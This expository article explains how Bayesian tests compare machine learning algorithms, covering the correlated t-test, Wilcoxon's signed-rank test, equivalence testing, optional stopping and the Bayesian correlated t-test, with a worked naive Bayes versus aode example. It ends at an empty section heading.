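# Bayesian tests for comparing algorithms and the Dirichlet process

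## Comparing two algorithms with a significance test

Bayesian tests for comparing algorithms use scores on shared data sets or test questions to estimate the probability that one algorithm performs better than another. They are used mainly in machine learning. A researcher who proposes a new learning algorithm usually runs it and an older one on a collection of data sets and publishes a table of accuracies. Those accuracies depend partly on which examples ended up in the training and test data, so a lead of one percentage point may be due to a better algorithm or to chance.

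Since the late 1990s, researchers have mostly used null hypothesis significance testing (NHST) to compare the performance of two algorithms. The analyst assumes that there is no difference, and rejects that assumption if data at least as extreme as those observed would be rare under it. Bayesian tests use the same scores to compute a probability distribution over the size of the difference. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) argued that machine learning should abandon NHST in favour of Bayesian tests. Some Bayesian tests assume that the differences follow a bell-shaped curve. Nonparametric ones assume no particular shape and rely on the Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over probability distributions. Both kinds are adapted from older significance tests and keep much of their arithmetic.

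### Predictors, algorithms and populations of tasks

"Which is better?" can mean several things. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into a taxonomy of nine, and Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, condensed the ones about comparison into three:

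- Which of two trained predictors is better on a task?
- Which of two learning algorithms is better on a task?
- Which of two learning algorithms is better across a population of tasks?

A predictor is a rule that takes an input and returns an answer. Dietterich's example is a company that wants the most accurate classifier it can find to build into an instrument for classifying blood cells. A learning algorithm is the procedure that produces such rules from examples. Dietterich's example is an email program that uses the messages each user flags to learn to filter junk. The vendor has to choose an algorithm without knowing what mail will train it, and a filter's success on one mailbox is only weak evidence about the next. The question about a population of tasks also covers kinds of data that nobody has tried yet. Dietterich called it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question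 in machine learning" and left it to future research.

The questions differ in what the analyst must treat as random. For two fixed predictors, it is the choice of test examples. For two algorithms on one task, it also includes the choice of training examples and any randomness inside the algorithms, such as the starting weights of a neural network. For a population of tasks, the data sets are the sample. A hundred thousand test examples from one data set can therefore be enough to compare two fixed predictors, but they count as only one observation when the comparison is across tasks.

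### Paired scores and the p-value

The simplest case compares two fixed predictors, A and B. Suppose that both answer the same test questions, and that A alone is right on seven of them and B alone is right on three. Under the null hypothesis that they have the same error rate, each of these ten questions is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that ten fair tosses split at least as unevenly as seven to three, in either direction, is 352/1024, or about 0.34.

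That number is the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, analysts reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. If the test's assumptions hold, this keeps the rate of Type I errors, meaning rejections of a true null hypothesis, at 5% or less. A split of seven to three is not nearly enough to reject the null hypothesis. McNemar's test, which Dietterich recommends for algorithms that need too much computation to run more than once, follows the same reasoning with an approximate formula and gives almost the same value here. The p-value is not the probability that A and B are equally good, and much of the criticism of significance tests stems from this misreading.

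The example works with paired scores: it looks at the score difference z, here A's score minus B's on the same question. Williams explains the benefit with a simple additive model. A's score on a question is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of A, an effect of the question and some noise. B's score has the same form. Subtracting one from the other removes the overall mean and the effect of the question, and leaves

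z = (effect of A − effect of B) + noise.

Hard questions lower both algorithms' scores, so their effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other on each question. Drug trials often can't pair results this way, because a patient can usually take only one of the two drugs. Both algorithms can be run on the same questions, so a comparison that ignores the pairing is needlessly imprecise.

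### Cross-validation and the running example

Many data sets are too small to provide a large test set, so researchers usually use K-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into K equal parts, called folds. They train the algorithm on all but one fold, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until each fold has been the test set once. To compare two algorithms, they use the same training and test folds for both and record the difference in score each time.

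Benavoli and colleagues made such a comparison between two classifiers, which serves as a running example here. Naive Bayes (nbc) assumes that the features of an example are independent of one another given its class. Averaged one-dependence estimators (aode) relax that assumption by averaging over several models, each of which lets the features depend on one chosen feature as well as on the class. Benavoli and colleagues measured the accuracy of both classifiers on 54 data sets from the website of Weka, a machine learning toolkit. On each data set, they did 10 runs of 10-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into new folds for each run, which gave 100 score differences per data set.

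In this example, z is nbc's accuracy minus aode's, so negative values favour aode. On the first fold of the data set *anneal*, nbc scored 94.44% and aode 96.67%, a difference of −2.23 percentage points. The average of all 100 differences on *anneal* is −1.94 points. By this average, aode is ahead on 44 of the 54 data sets, nbc is ahead on 8, and they tie exactly on 2. Aode leads by more than ten points on three data sets, whereas nbc's largest lead is 4.4 points. Because of aode's large leads, the mean of the 54 averages is −1.9 points, while the median is only −0.7.

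### The correlated t-test on a single data set

To test whether aode is really the better algorithm on *anneal*, the ordinary paired t-test would divide the mean m of the n differences by its estimated standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. It would then compare the result with a Student distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The test assumes that the n differences are independent, but in cross-validation they are not, because the training sets overlap. In a 10-fold run, any two training sets share 80% of the whole data set, which is eight ninths of each training set. If the shared data happen to suit aode, aode benefits in fold after fold.

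Dietterich used simulations to measure how often t-tests reject true null hypotheses. A t-test on 10-fold cross-validation results rejected them somewhat too often. A t-test on repeated random splits into training and test data rejected them so often that he advised against ever using it.

The correlated t-test repairs the standard error. Its statistic is

t = m / ( s · √(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)) ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the n differences. The p-value comes from a Student distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, as in the ordinary test. With ρ = 0 the formula turns back into the ordinary t-test.

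The extra term has two causes. Let σ² be the true variance of a single difference, and let ρ be the correlation between every pair of differences. The variance of their mean is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which is larger than the σ²/n of independent data. The observed variance s² is also too small, averaging only σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever the folds share moves all the differences together and adds nothing to the spread among them. Dividing the variance of the mean by the average value of s² gives 1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ), the factor by which the test multiplies s².

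For *anneal*, m = −0.0194, s = 0.01583, n = 100 and ρ = 0.1. The factor 1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ) is 0.01 + 0.111 = 0.121, so t = −3.52 and the two-sided p-value is 0.00065. The ordinary t-test would have given t = −12.3. The corrected test still rejects the null hypothesis, but on a data set where the two algorithms perform more similarly, the correction would often change the result. More runs of cross-validation shrink 1/n towards zero but leave ρ/(1 − ρ) unchanged, so with ten folds the standard error can never drop below a third of s.

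The correlation ρ cannot be estimated from the 100 differences, because the same spread s could come from a small σ² with no correlation or from a large σ² with a strong one. Bengio and Grandvalet proved a general form of this result in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. The variance of a cross-validation average depends on three quantities: the variance of the error on a single example, the covariance of two errors in the same test fold, and the covariance of two errors in different folds. An unbiased estimator built from products of the observed errors would have to give the three kinds of product weights that add up to one. But the unknown mean error cancels out only if the same weights add up to zero, so no such estimator exists. Repeating the procedure with new folds does not help, because the new results come from the same data and are not an independent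 sample. In Bengio and Grandvalet's experiments, the bias from ignoring the correlations could be as large as the variance itself.

Analysts therefore fix ρ by a rule of thumb from Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, who set it equal to the share of the data used for testing. With ten folds that is 1/10. The only justification for the rule is that it works tolerably well. It assigns the same correlation to a stable algorithm and to one whose output changes with every altered training example. Nadeau and Bengio also devised it for random splits, where test sets may overlap, while the test sets in cross-validation folds never do. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the rule anyway, as does most of the field. Weka's *PairedCorrectedTTester* implements a corrected t-test based on Nadeau and Bengio's work. The correlated t-test finds a significant difference between nbc and aode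 on 19 of the 54 data sets.

### The signed-rank test across data sets

We cannot tell from fifty-four separate test results which classifier is likely to do better on a new data set. Counting the significant results is a poor way to find out, as Demšar (2006) showed with a thought experiment in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Suppose that algorithm A beats B on each of a thousand data sets, but never significantly. The count of significant wins would be zero, even though chance could hardly explain a thousand wins in a row.

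Demšar reduces each data set to one number, the average score difference, and treats the data sets as the sample. This avoids the problem with ρ because cross-validation is used only to produce a reliable average, and the test relies on the variation between data sets, which are independent of one another. However, the test no longer accounts for how precise each average is.

Researchers commonly ran a paired t-test on these averages. Demšar found 174 papers comparing classifiers in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003, and reported that pairwise t-tests were about the only method used to assess significance. He objected that a two-point difference may mean something different on an easy data set than on a hard one, so the average of such differences has no clear meaning. He also objected that with fewer than about 30 data sets, the test requires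 normally distributed differences, and there is no good way to check normality with so few. Finally, a single extreme data set can inflate the standard error and hide a real difference.

He recommended Wilcoxon's signed-rank test instead of the t-test. It uses only the signs of the differences and the ranks of their absolute sizes. For example, if four data sets have score differences −2, −1, 4 and 5, their order by absolute size is −1, −2, 4, 5, with ranks 1, 2, 3, 4. The statistic t is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences, 3 + 4 = 7. Adding the differences in pairs, including each difference with itself, and counting the positive sums gives the same number, since seven of the ten sums are positive.

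Under the null hypothesis, each rank is equally likely to have a plus or minus sign, so there are 16 equally likely patterns of signs. Five of them give a rank sum of 7 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 5/16, or 0.31. If all four differences were positive, the p-value would still be 1/16, or 0.0625, so a sample this small cannot reach significance at 0.05.

For larger samples, a normal approximation replaces the counting. With q data sets, the rank sum under the null hypothesis has mean q(q + 1)/4 and variance q(q + 1)(2q + 1)/24. In the nbc–aode comparison, the ranks of the eight data sets that favour nbc add up to 162. Dropping the two ties leaves q = 52 and an expected sum of 689. The observed sum is 4.8 standard deviations below that, which gives a p-value of about one in a million.

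All patterns of signs are equally likely only if the distribution of the differences is symmetric around zero, meaning that a difference of +z is as probable as one of −z for every size z. Suppose an algorithm wins narrowly on 27 data sets and loses heavily on the other 27. The median difference could well be zero, but the wins occupy the 27 lowest ranks. Those ranks sum to 378, compared with an expected 742.5 under symmetry, and the p-value is 0.002. Someone who takes the test to be about the median, as its textbook null hypothesis suggests, could then wrongly conclude that the median is not zero. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a strict user would test for symmetry first, that almost nobody does, and that passing such a test would not prove symmetry.

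The nbc–aode differences do not look symmetric, because they have a long tail of data sets on which nbc loses heavily. This matters little here, since the sign test, which ignores the sizes of the differences and does not assume symmetry, gives the same result. With the two ties split evenly, aode wins on 45 of 54 data sets, and Demšar's formula requires about 34 wins for significance at the 5% level. The sign test makes few assumptions but has low power. On small collections it rarely rejects the null hypothesis unless one algorithm wins on almost every data set, so Demšar preferred the signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers. For more than two, he recommended the Friedman test, which ranks all the algorithms on each data set.

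Demšar illustrated the signed-rank test by comparing the decision-tree learner C4.5 with a version that tunes the minimum leaf size. On 14 data sets, the ranks in favour of tuning added up to 93 and those against it to 12. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when the smaller sum is 21 or less, so tuning helps. In 2015, *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing in Machine Learning*, by Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, called Demšar's article a "highly-cited tutorial" and described the signed-rank test as the recommended way to compare two classifiers on multiple data sets. Demšar later joined Benavoli and Corani in writing *Time for a Change*, which argues against the framework his article had helped to establish.

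### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Unlike a p-value, a Bayesian analysis of the ten disagreements between predictors A and B gives a probability distribution for φ, the probability that A is right when the two disagree. If φ is above one half, A is the better predictor. The analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about φ before the data. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally credible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each value of φ. For A's seven wins and three losses, it is proportional to φ⁷(1 − φ)³. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of φ after the data.

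In this example the posterior is a Beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters 7 + 1 and 3 + 1. Its mean is 0.67, and 89% of its area lies above one half, so the probability that A is better is 0.89, given the uniform prior. The same data gave a p-value of 0.34, which does not conflict with this result because the two figures measure different things. Williams uses the same model for a Bayesian version of McNemar's test.

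The probability of 0.89 depends on the prior. An analyst who expects the predictors to be about equally good might start from a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 10, which is equivalent to adding nine earlier wins for each predictor to the uniform prior. The posterior probability that A is better is then 0.77. The choice of prior matters here because there are only ten disagreements. With several hundred, both priors would give nearly the same probability.

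Bayesian model comparison is another way to analyse such data, and it can favour a different conclusion. It compares how well two models predicted the data, one in which φ is exactly one half and one in which φ may take any value. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give the observed result. The model with φ fixed at one half gives a seven-to-three result a probability of 0.117. The model with a uniform prior gives each of the eleven possible results the same probability, 0.091. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.3 in favour of exact equality, even though the same data made A the probable winner, with probability 0.89. The two analyses differ because model comparison gives the single point φ = ½ a positive prior probability, while the uniform prior gives it zero.

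The choice between the two approaches depends on whether exact equality is a serious possibility. Benavoli and colleagues think it is not for two different learning algorithms, because no two classifiers have perfectly equal accuracy. They prefer Bayesian estimation, which does not single out any value and reports the whole posterior, so a reader can see the difference's direction and probable size. The correlated t-test and the signed-rank test both have Bayesian counterparts that use estimation.

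## The case against significance tests and the replies to it

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a significance test "does not answer the question we ask". A researcher wants to know how probable it is that a new algorithm beats the old one, and by how much. Five premises carry most of their argument:

1. A p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis.
2. Two algorithms are never exactly equal, so enough data will always reject the null hypothesis.
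3. A p-value mixes the size of a difference with the size of the sample.
4. A non-significant result is no evidence that two algorithms are equal.
5. A p-value depends on the plan by which the analyst collected the data.

Statisticians agree on much of this, but they disagree about whether it is a reason to give up significance tests or only to use them with more care.

### P-values and the probability of a hypothesis

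On the data set *audiology*, the correlated t-test gives a p-value of 0.622 for the difference between nbc and aode. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the two classifiers perform equally well, so it does not mean there is a 62% probability that they do. Benavoli and colleagues found a similar mistake in a published conclusion that a method outperformed the others "at the 90% confidence level", as if 90% were the probability that it was better.

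The American Statistical Association (ASA) has warned against the same misreading. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) lists six principles for using p-values, the second of which is that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true.

People misread the significance level in a similar way. A level of 5% limits the share of true null hypotheses that the test rejects, but not the share of rejections that are wrong. Suppose researchers test 100 new algorithms, of which 90 perform exactly like the old one and 10 are better, and the test detects half of the better ones. They can expect 4.5 false rejections and 5 correct ones, so almost half of the improvements they announce will be false.

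Defenders of the p-value reply that the fault lies with the people who interpret it. The statistician Yoav Benjamini titled his comment on the ASA statement "It's not the p-values' fault". A significance test limits false rejections without requiring a prior, and a posterior probability cannot replace that guarantee.

The first premise also fits badly with the second. If exact equality never occurs, the null hypothesis has probability zero before anyone collects data, so nobody needs to estimate it. The probability that A is better than B is more useful. Under one particular prior, it equals one minus the one-sided p-value of the correlated t-test, so in that case the misreading does no harm. The first premise is true and is a good reason to compute a posterior when the researcher wants a probability, but it does not show that limiting false rejections is pointless.

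### Exact equality and the hepatitis example

Benavoli and colleagues use the *hepatitis* data set to show that enough data can make a trivial difference significant. Over 100 cross-validation results, nbc is on average 0.212 percentage points less accurate than aode, and practically all of the differences lie within one point of zero. The correlated t-test gives a p-value of 0.077 with 15 of the results and 0.048 with all 100, which makes the difference significant.

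The example proves that a significant difference can be trivial, but not that more cross-validation can make any difference significant. In the correlated t-test's variance factor, 1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ), more repeats shrink only the first term. The factor falls from 0.178 for 15 results to 0.121 for 100. For the same spread s, this reduces the standard error by only 17%, compared with 61% if the results were independent.

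Further repeats would lower the p-value very little. A p-value of 0.048 implies a t-statistic of about −2.0, and so a spread s of about 0.30 points. If the mean difference and the spread stayed the same, infinitely many repeats would bring t to −2.09 and the p-value to 0.037. With a mean difference half as large, the p-value would level off at about 0.30, so the difference would never become significant.

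The premise does apply when the additional data carry new information. More test cases make each accuracy estimate more precise, and more data sets do the same for an average across data sets. If one of two fixed predictors is right on 51% of the questions where they disagree, this tiny lead becomes significant at just under 10,000 such questions.

Benavoli and colleagues also compared two algorithms across 54 data sets. They used j48, Weka's version of the decision-tree learner C4.5, and j48gr, which grafts extra branches onto the finished tree. The correlated t-test finds a significant difference on only 4 of the data sets. The signed-rank test across all 54 gives a p-value that rounds to 0.000, even though the differences in accuracy are very small. Because the signed-rank test relies on ranks, a tiny gain is enough for significance if it recurs on most data sets.

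Still, most collections of data sets are too small for every null hypothesis to be rejected. In a t-test across data sets, a mean difference of one tenth of the standard deviation becomes significant only with nearly 400 data sets. A rejection is also informative even if exact equality is impossible, because it indicates which algorithm performs better. The second premise is therefore strongest for large test sets and for small, consistent gains, where a reader needs to know how large the difference is.

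### Effect size and sample size

The ordinary t-statistic is the product of two numbers:

t = (m/s) · √n.

The ratio m/s is an effect size called Cohen's d, the mean difference in units of the standard deviation. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The other factor, √n, depends only on the sample size. The same t-statistic, and nearly the same p-value, can come from a large effect in a small sample or from a small effect in a large one.

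Williams uses Cohen's g for answers that are either right or wrong. It is the share of disagreements that one predictor wins, minus one half. The earlier example of seven wins to three has a g of 0.2, which counts as medium, and a p-value of 0.34. A split of 5,200 to 4,800 has a g of 0.02, which counts as negligible, but a p-value below 0.0001. Ranking the two results by p-value would wrongly put the negligible difference above the medium one.

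A p-value also does not show how much the results vary. Benavoli and colleagues point to *ecoli* and *iris*, where the p-values are both about 0.001. On *ecoli*, the differences range from 10 points in favour of nbc to 25 points in favour of aode. On *iris*, they range only from zero to 7 points in favour of aode.

An analyst can fix most of this without Bayesian methods by reporting a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval contains every value of the true difference that the test would not reject at the 5% level. For *hepatitis*, the figures above give an interval from −0.42 to −0.002 percentage points. For *anneal*, the interval runs from −3.0 to −0.8. Both intervals exclude zero, so both differences are significant, but the *hepatitis* interval contains only differences smaller than half a point.

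The third premise is thus a good argument against publishing p-values alone, and the ASA makes the same point in its fifth principle, but it is a weak argument for Bayesian tests in particular. A 95% confidence interval does not give the probability that the true difference lies in that particular interval. The 95% is how often such intervals contain the true difference over many repetitions.

### Non-significant results and equivalence tests

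A non-significant result may mean that two algorithms perform alike or that there are too few data to tell. In *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, Wainer (2016) compared the three most accurate methods pairwise: random forests, gradient boosting and a support vector machine. All three p-values rounded to 1.00, but Wainer declined to call the methods equivalent because failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove it.

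Frequentist statistics has a tool for this purpose. An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and rejects it if the data show the difference to be smaller. Drug researchers developed such tests to check whether two drugs have the same effect in the body. The most popular version is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which *baymedr* (2019), an article on software for clinical trial designs, describes as follows:

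1. Before analysing the data, choose the smallest difference that would matter, for example one percentage point.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the true difference lies below −1.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the true difference lies above +1.
4. Conclude that the algorithms are equivalent if both p-values are below 0.05.

On *hepatitis*, the mean difference is −0.212 and the standard error is 0.106. The t-statistic is (−0.212 + 1)/0.106 = 7.4 for the lower test and (−0.212 − 1)/0.106 = −11.4 for the upper test. Both p-values are far below 0.05, so nbc and aode are equivalent to within one point. The difference is also significant in the ordinary test on the same data. These results are compatible because the difference is probably not zero but almost certainly too small to matter.

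*REACT to NHST* (2023) notes that, at the 5% level, TOST finds equivalence exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins. For *hepatitis*, this interval runs from −0.39 to −0.04, so TOST finds equivalence. For *audiology*, it runs from −1.1 to 0.6 and crosses the lower margin, so the p-value of 0.622 does not establish equivalence. *REACT to NHST* objects that TOST can only find equivalence or reach no conclusion, but the same interval can also show a difference that matters. For *anneal*, it lies entirely below −1, so aode leads by more than one point.

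Some researchers have argued that Bayesian methods detect equivalence better. A simulation study by Linde and colleagues recommended Bayes factors because TOST and a Bayesian interval rule performed poorly in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the methods differed mainly in how strict they were. They adjusted the Bayesian methods to wrongly declare equivalence no more often than a frequentist test would, then repeated the study for 1,836 combinations of true difference, sample size, margin and prior, with 25,000 simulated data sets for each.

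After this adjustment, both Bayesian methods detected equivalence almost exactly as often as the best frequentist test. Changing the width of the prior made no visible difference. TOST was less powerful than the best frequentist test when samples were small or margins narrow. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that using these results to argue for one school over the other is like "tilting at windmills". They simulated two independent groups of normally distributed data, so their study does not directly cover cross-validation or signed-rank tests.

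Their simulations also show that a conventional threshold is a poor guide to error rates. The Bayes factor needed to keep false declarations of equivalence at 5% ranged from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, the margin and the prior. A fixed threshold of 10 would therefore be lenient in some studies and strict in others.

Frequentists and Bayesians both need a margin below which they treat a difference between algorithms as irrelevant. Campbell and Gustafson warn that a frequentist margin must not depend on the observed standard deviation, because a valid hypothesis cannot change with the data. Wainer took the margin for his Bayesian analysis from the data. He split each data set in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, and then swapped them. For good classifiers, the median change in error rate was 1.12 points, which he used as the margin. This measures how much an error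 rate fluctuates, not how much a difference matters. A gain of half a point may be worth having if it recurs in thousands of applications.

The fourth premise is correct about the usual test of exact equality, and interpreting "no significant difference" as "no difference" is a mistake. But equivalence tests correct that mistake within frequentist statistics.

### The sampling plan and optional stopping

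The same data can give different p-values depending on when the analyst planned to stop. Suppose again that predictor A wins seven disagreements and B wins three. If the analyst planned to stop after ten disagreements, the one-sided p-value is 176/1024, or 0.17. If the analyst planned to stop at B's third win, a result at least as favourable to A means that B won at most two of the first nine disagreements, so the p-value is 46/512, or 0.09.

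The likelihood has the same shape under both plans, so with a uniform prior the probability that A is better is 0.89 either way. Benavoli and colleagues count this as an advantage of Bayesian analysis. They add that machine learning researchers typically use all the data sets they can get, and that nobody adjusts the p-value for this.

If availability alone determines the number of data sets, the usual p-value needs no adjustment. It does need adjustment under optional stopping, where the analyst looks at the results so far to decide whether to collect more. If two algorithms are equally good and an analyst tests at five evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, the probability of a false rejection is about 14%.

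A Bayesian decision rule can have the same problem. For normally distributed scores and a flat prior, the posterior probability that one algorithm is better exceeds 0.975 exactly when the two-sided p-value is below 0.05. So an analyst who stops the first time this happens will also name a false winner about 14% of the time. Peeking changes how often the rule leads to an error, even though the posterior for the same data stays the same.

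Many Bayesians consider optional stopping harmless, a view the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported with simulations of Bayes factors. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeated and extended these simulations. The true effect was zero in half of the simulated experiments and drawn from the prior in the other half. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the two hypotheses were true in about that proportion, so the odds were accurate on average even with optional stopping.

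This works because the simulated effects came from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald then fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations and kept a standard default prior. The odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size but clearly wrong with optional stopping, where experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence on average.

De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only an analyst who truly believes the prior can ignore the stopping rule in this sense. Few people believe a default prior that literally. In one of their examples, the default prior gives a probability above 5% that a new fertiliser makes two-metre corn grow at least six metres taller.

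Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice for an unknown proportion such as φ, takes one form if the analyst stops after ten disagreements and another if the analyst stops at B's third win, so the posterior depends on the stopping rule too.

Some Bayes factors do limit the rate of false rejections. Suppose the null hypothesis is a single distribution, such as φ = ½, and the analyst starts from even odds and rejects it only when the odds against it reach 20 to 1. The rate of false rejections then stays at or below 5%, however often the analyst checks the results. For null hypotheses with unknown parameters, the guarantee holds only in special cases. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) distinguishes three senses in which Bayes factors might handle optional stopping, and finds that whether they do depends on the models, the priors and the goal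 of the analysis. Benavoli and colleagues recommend estimation rather than Bayes factors, so the 5% guarantee does not cover their decision rules.

The fifth premise is true of p-values, but it is the weakest reason to abandon them. Researchers who care how often they report a false improvement have to account for the stopping rule, whichever kind of test they use.

### The position of the American Statistical Association

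Benavoli and colleagues overstate the ASA's 2016 text when they cite it as "a statement against p-values". The text calls the p-value a "useful statistical measure" that people commonly misuse. It lists Bayesian methods among several alternatives, including confidence intervals, and notes that all of them require further assumptions. The drafting group left out error types and statistical power to keep the statement simple, so the statement does not settle which methods make fewer mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also cite a psychology journal's ban on significance tests as a sign of progress, whereas Wasserstein and Lazar mention it as an example of the "radical choices" to which doubts about science can lead.

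In 2019, an editorial in *The American Statistician*, a journal of the American Statistical Association (ASA), recommended that researchers stop using "p < 0.05" and the phrase "statistically significant". The ASA's president then set up a task force, partly because readers might mistake the editorial for official policy. The task force's 2021 report, *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, describes p-values and significance tests as "important tools that should not be abandoned". It lists both Bayesian and frequentist measures of uncertainty and states that no single measure serves all purposes. It accepts thresholds when someone has to make a decision, provided that they reflect the goals of the study and the consequences of errors.

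In March 2026, Williams still recommended Bayesian estimation for comparing machine learning models. The reasons come from the 2016 statement: a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis, a threshold alone should not decide a conclusion, and significance does not measure the size of an effect. Confidence intervals and equivalence tests largely address the last two problems, but they do not give the probability that one algorithm is better than the other. A researcher who wants that probability needs a posterior and must therefore choose a prior.

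## The posterior over a difference on one data set

The correlated t-test has a Bayesian counterpart that uses the same scores and, with one particular prior, gives the same numbers. Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, derived it for cross-validation results on a single data set. The test produces a posterior for μ, the true mean difference in accuracy, which is the average difference one would find by training both algorithms on many new training sets of the same size and testing them on new data. In the running example, each difference is nbc's accuracy minus aode's, so a negative μ means aode is more accurate.

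### A model for correlated differences

Corani and Benavoli assume that each of the n differences follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that any two of them have the same correlation ρ. An equivalent description splits each difference into three parts:

xᵢ = μ + c + eᵢ.

All the folds share the error c, which has variance ρσ², and each fold i also has its own error eᵢ, which has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

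The likelihood of this model depends on the scores only through their mean m and standard deviation s. Up to a constant factor, it is

σ⁻ⁿ · exp( −[ (n − 1)s²/(1 − ρ) + A(μ − m)² ] / (2σ²) ), where A = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The quantity A is the number of independent differences that would carry as much information about μ as the correlated differences do. With 100 differences and ρ = 0.1, A is 9.2, and further runs of cross-validation cannot raise it above 1/ρ = 10.

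Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, justify the normal distribution by the central limit theorem, since a fold's accuracy is an average over its test examples and averages tend to be normally distributed. This justification is stronger for large data sets than for small ones. In the data set *zoo*, each fold contains only 10 or 11 examples, so one more error lowers a fold's accuracy by nine or ten percentage points.

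The Bayesian version doesn't solve the problem of choosing ρ. Corani and Benavoli fitted μ and σ for each possible ρ and then looked for the ρ that made the scores most probable. That ρ is zero whatever the scores are, because the fitted likelihood is proportional to √((1 − ρ)/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)), which doesn't depend on the data and is largest at ρ = 0. They therefore keep the rule of thumb from the frequentist test.

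The test sets of different cross-validation runs also overlap, because each run reuses the same examples. Corani and Benavoli point out this second source of correlation, but they know of no method that accounts for it and do not include it in their model.

### From the prior to a Student posterior

The test gives the model's two remaining unknowns, μ and σ, a Normal-Gamma prior. The precision 1/σ² follows a Gamma distribution, which is defined on the positive numbers, with parameters a and b. For a given σ, μ follows a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance k₀σ². This prior is convenient because multiplying it by the likelihood gives another Normal-Gamma distribution, so the posterior has an exact formula and needs no simulation.

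The posterior mean of μ is a weighted average of the observed mean and the prior mean:

(A·m + μ₀/k₀) / (A + 1/k₀).

The prior thus counts as 1/k₀ independent differences, compared with A from the data. A small k₀ pulls the estimate strongly towards μ₀, and a very large k₀ leaves it at m.

Corani and Benavoli single out the setting μ₀ = 0, k₀ → ∞, a = −1/2 and b = 0, which they call the matching prior. These values make the prior flat over all values of μ and all orders of magnitude of σ. The prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, but the posterior is proper as long as the differences are not all identical.

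Averaging over the unknown σ leaves a posterior for μ alone. With the matching prior, this integral is proportional to

[ (n − 1)s²/(1 − ρ) + A(μ − m)² ]^(−n/2).

Dividing by the first term in the brackets gives

[ 1 + (μ − m)²/((n − 1)τ²) ]^(−n/2), with τ = s · √(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The posterior is a Student distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on m with scale τ. This scale equals the standard error in the frequentist correlated t-test. On *anneal*, where s is 1.58 percentage points, the posterior is centred on −1.94 points with a scale of 0.55 points.

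### The same numbers with a different meaning

With the matching prior, the posterior probability that μ is negative equals one minus the p-value of the one-sided test for a negative difference. On *anneal* the two-sided p-value was 0.00065. The one-sided p-value is half that, about 0.00033, so the probability that aode is more accurate is 0.9997. The match also holds for reference values other than zero. For example, the probability that μ is above −0.01 equals the p-value for the null hypothesis that μ is above −0.01. The 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior, has the same endpoints as the 95% confidence interval.

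Unlike the p-value, the posterior describes the uncertainty about μ with the data held fixed. Benavoli and colleagues stress that interpreting the same number this way lets an analyst make informed decisions. They are correct, but the interpretation depends entirely on the prior. Someone who finds the matching prior unreasonable has no reason to treat 0.9997 as the probability that aode is better.

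The matching prior is hard to believe if taken literally. It makes a difference of 90 points as credible as a difference of one point, and it allows impossible differences above 100 points. If we restrict it to the possible range from −100 to 100 points, the interval from −1 to 1 has a prior probability of 1%. Few researchers would choose this prior, because two good classifiers often differ by less than a point.

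The prior also fails when two algorithms get the same score on every fold. Then s is zero and the whole posterior is at μ = 0, which implies certainty that the algorithms are equally accurate, though a finite number of examples can't justify that certainty. A proper prior with a positive b would prevent this.

Simulations have shown that the correlated t-test rejects true null hypotheses at a rate much closer to the stated 5% than the ordinary t-test does. Because the Bayesian version matches the correlated t-test exactly, it leads to the same decisions and the result applies to it too, so Corani and Benavoli did not repeat the simulations. Unlike a p-value, the posterior can also serve as an input to a model for many data sets, and an analyst can use it to calculate the expected loss of a decision.

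The posterior for μ describes the average difference in accuracy, not individual results. On *anneal*, aode almost certainly has a higher average accuracy than nbc, but under the same model, the probability that it beats nbc on one new pair of training and test sets is about 0.86.

### The region of practical equivalence

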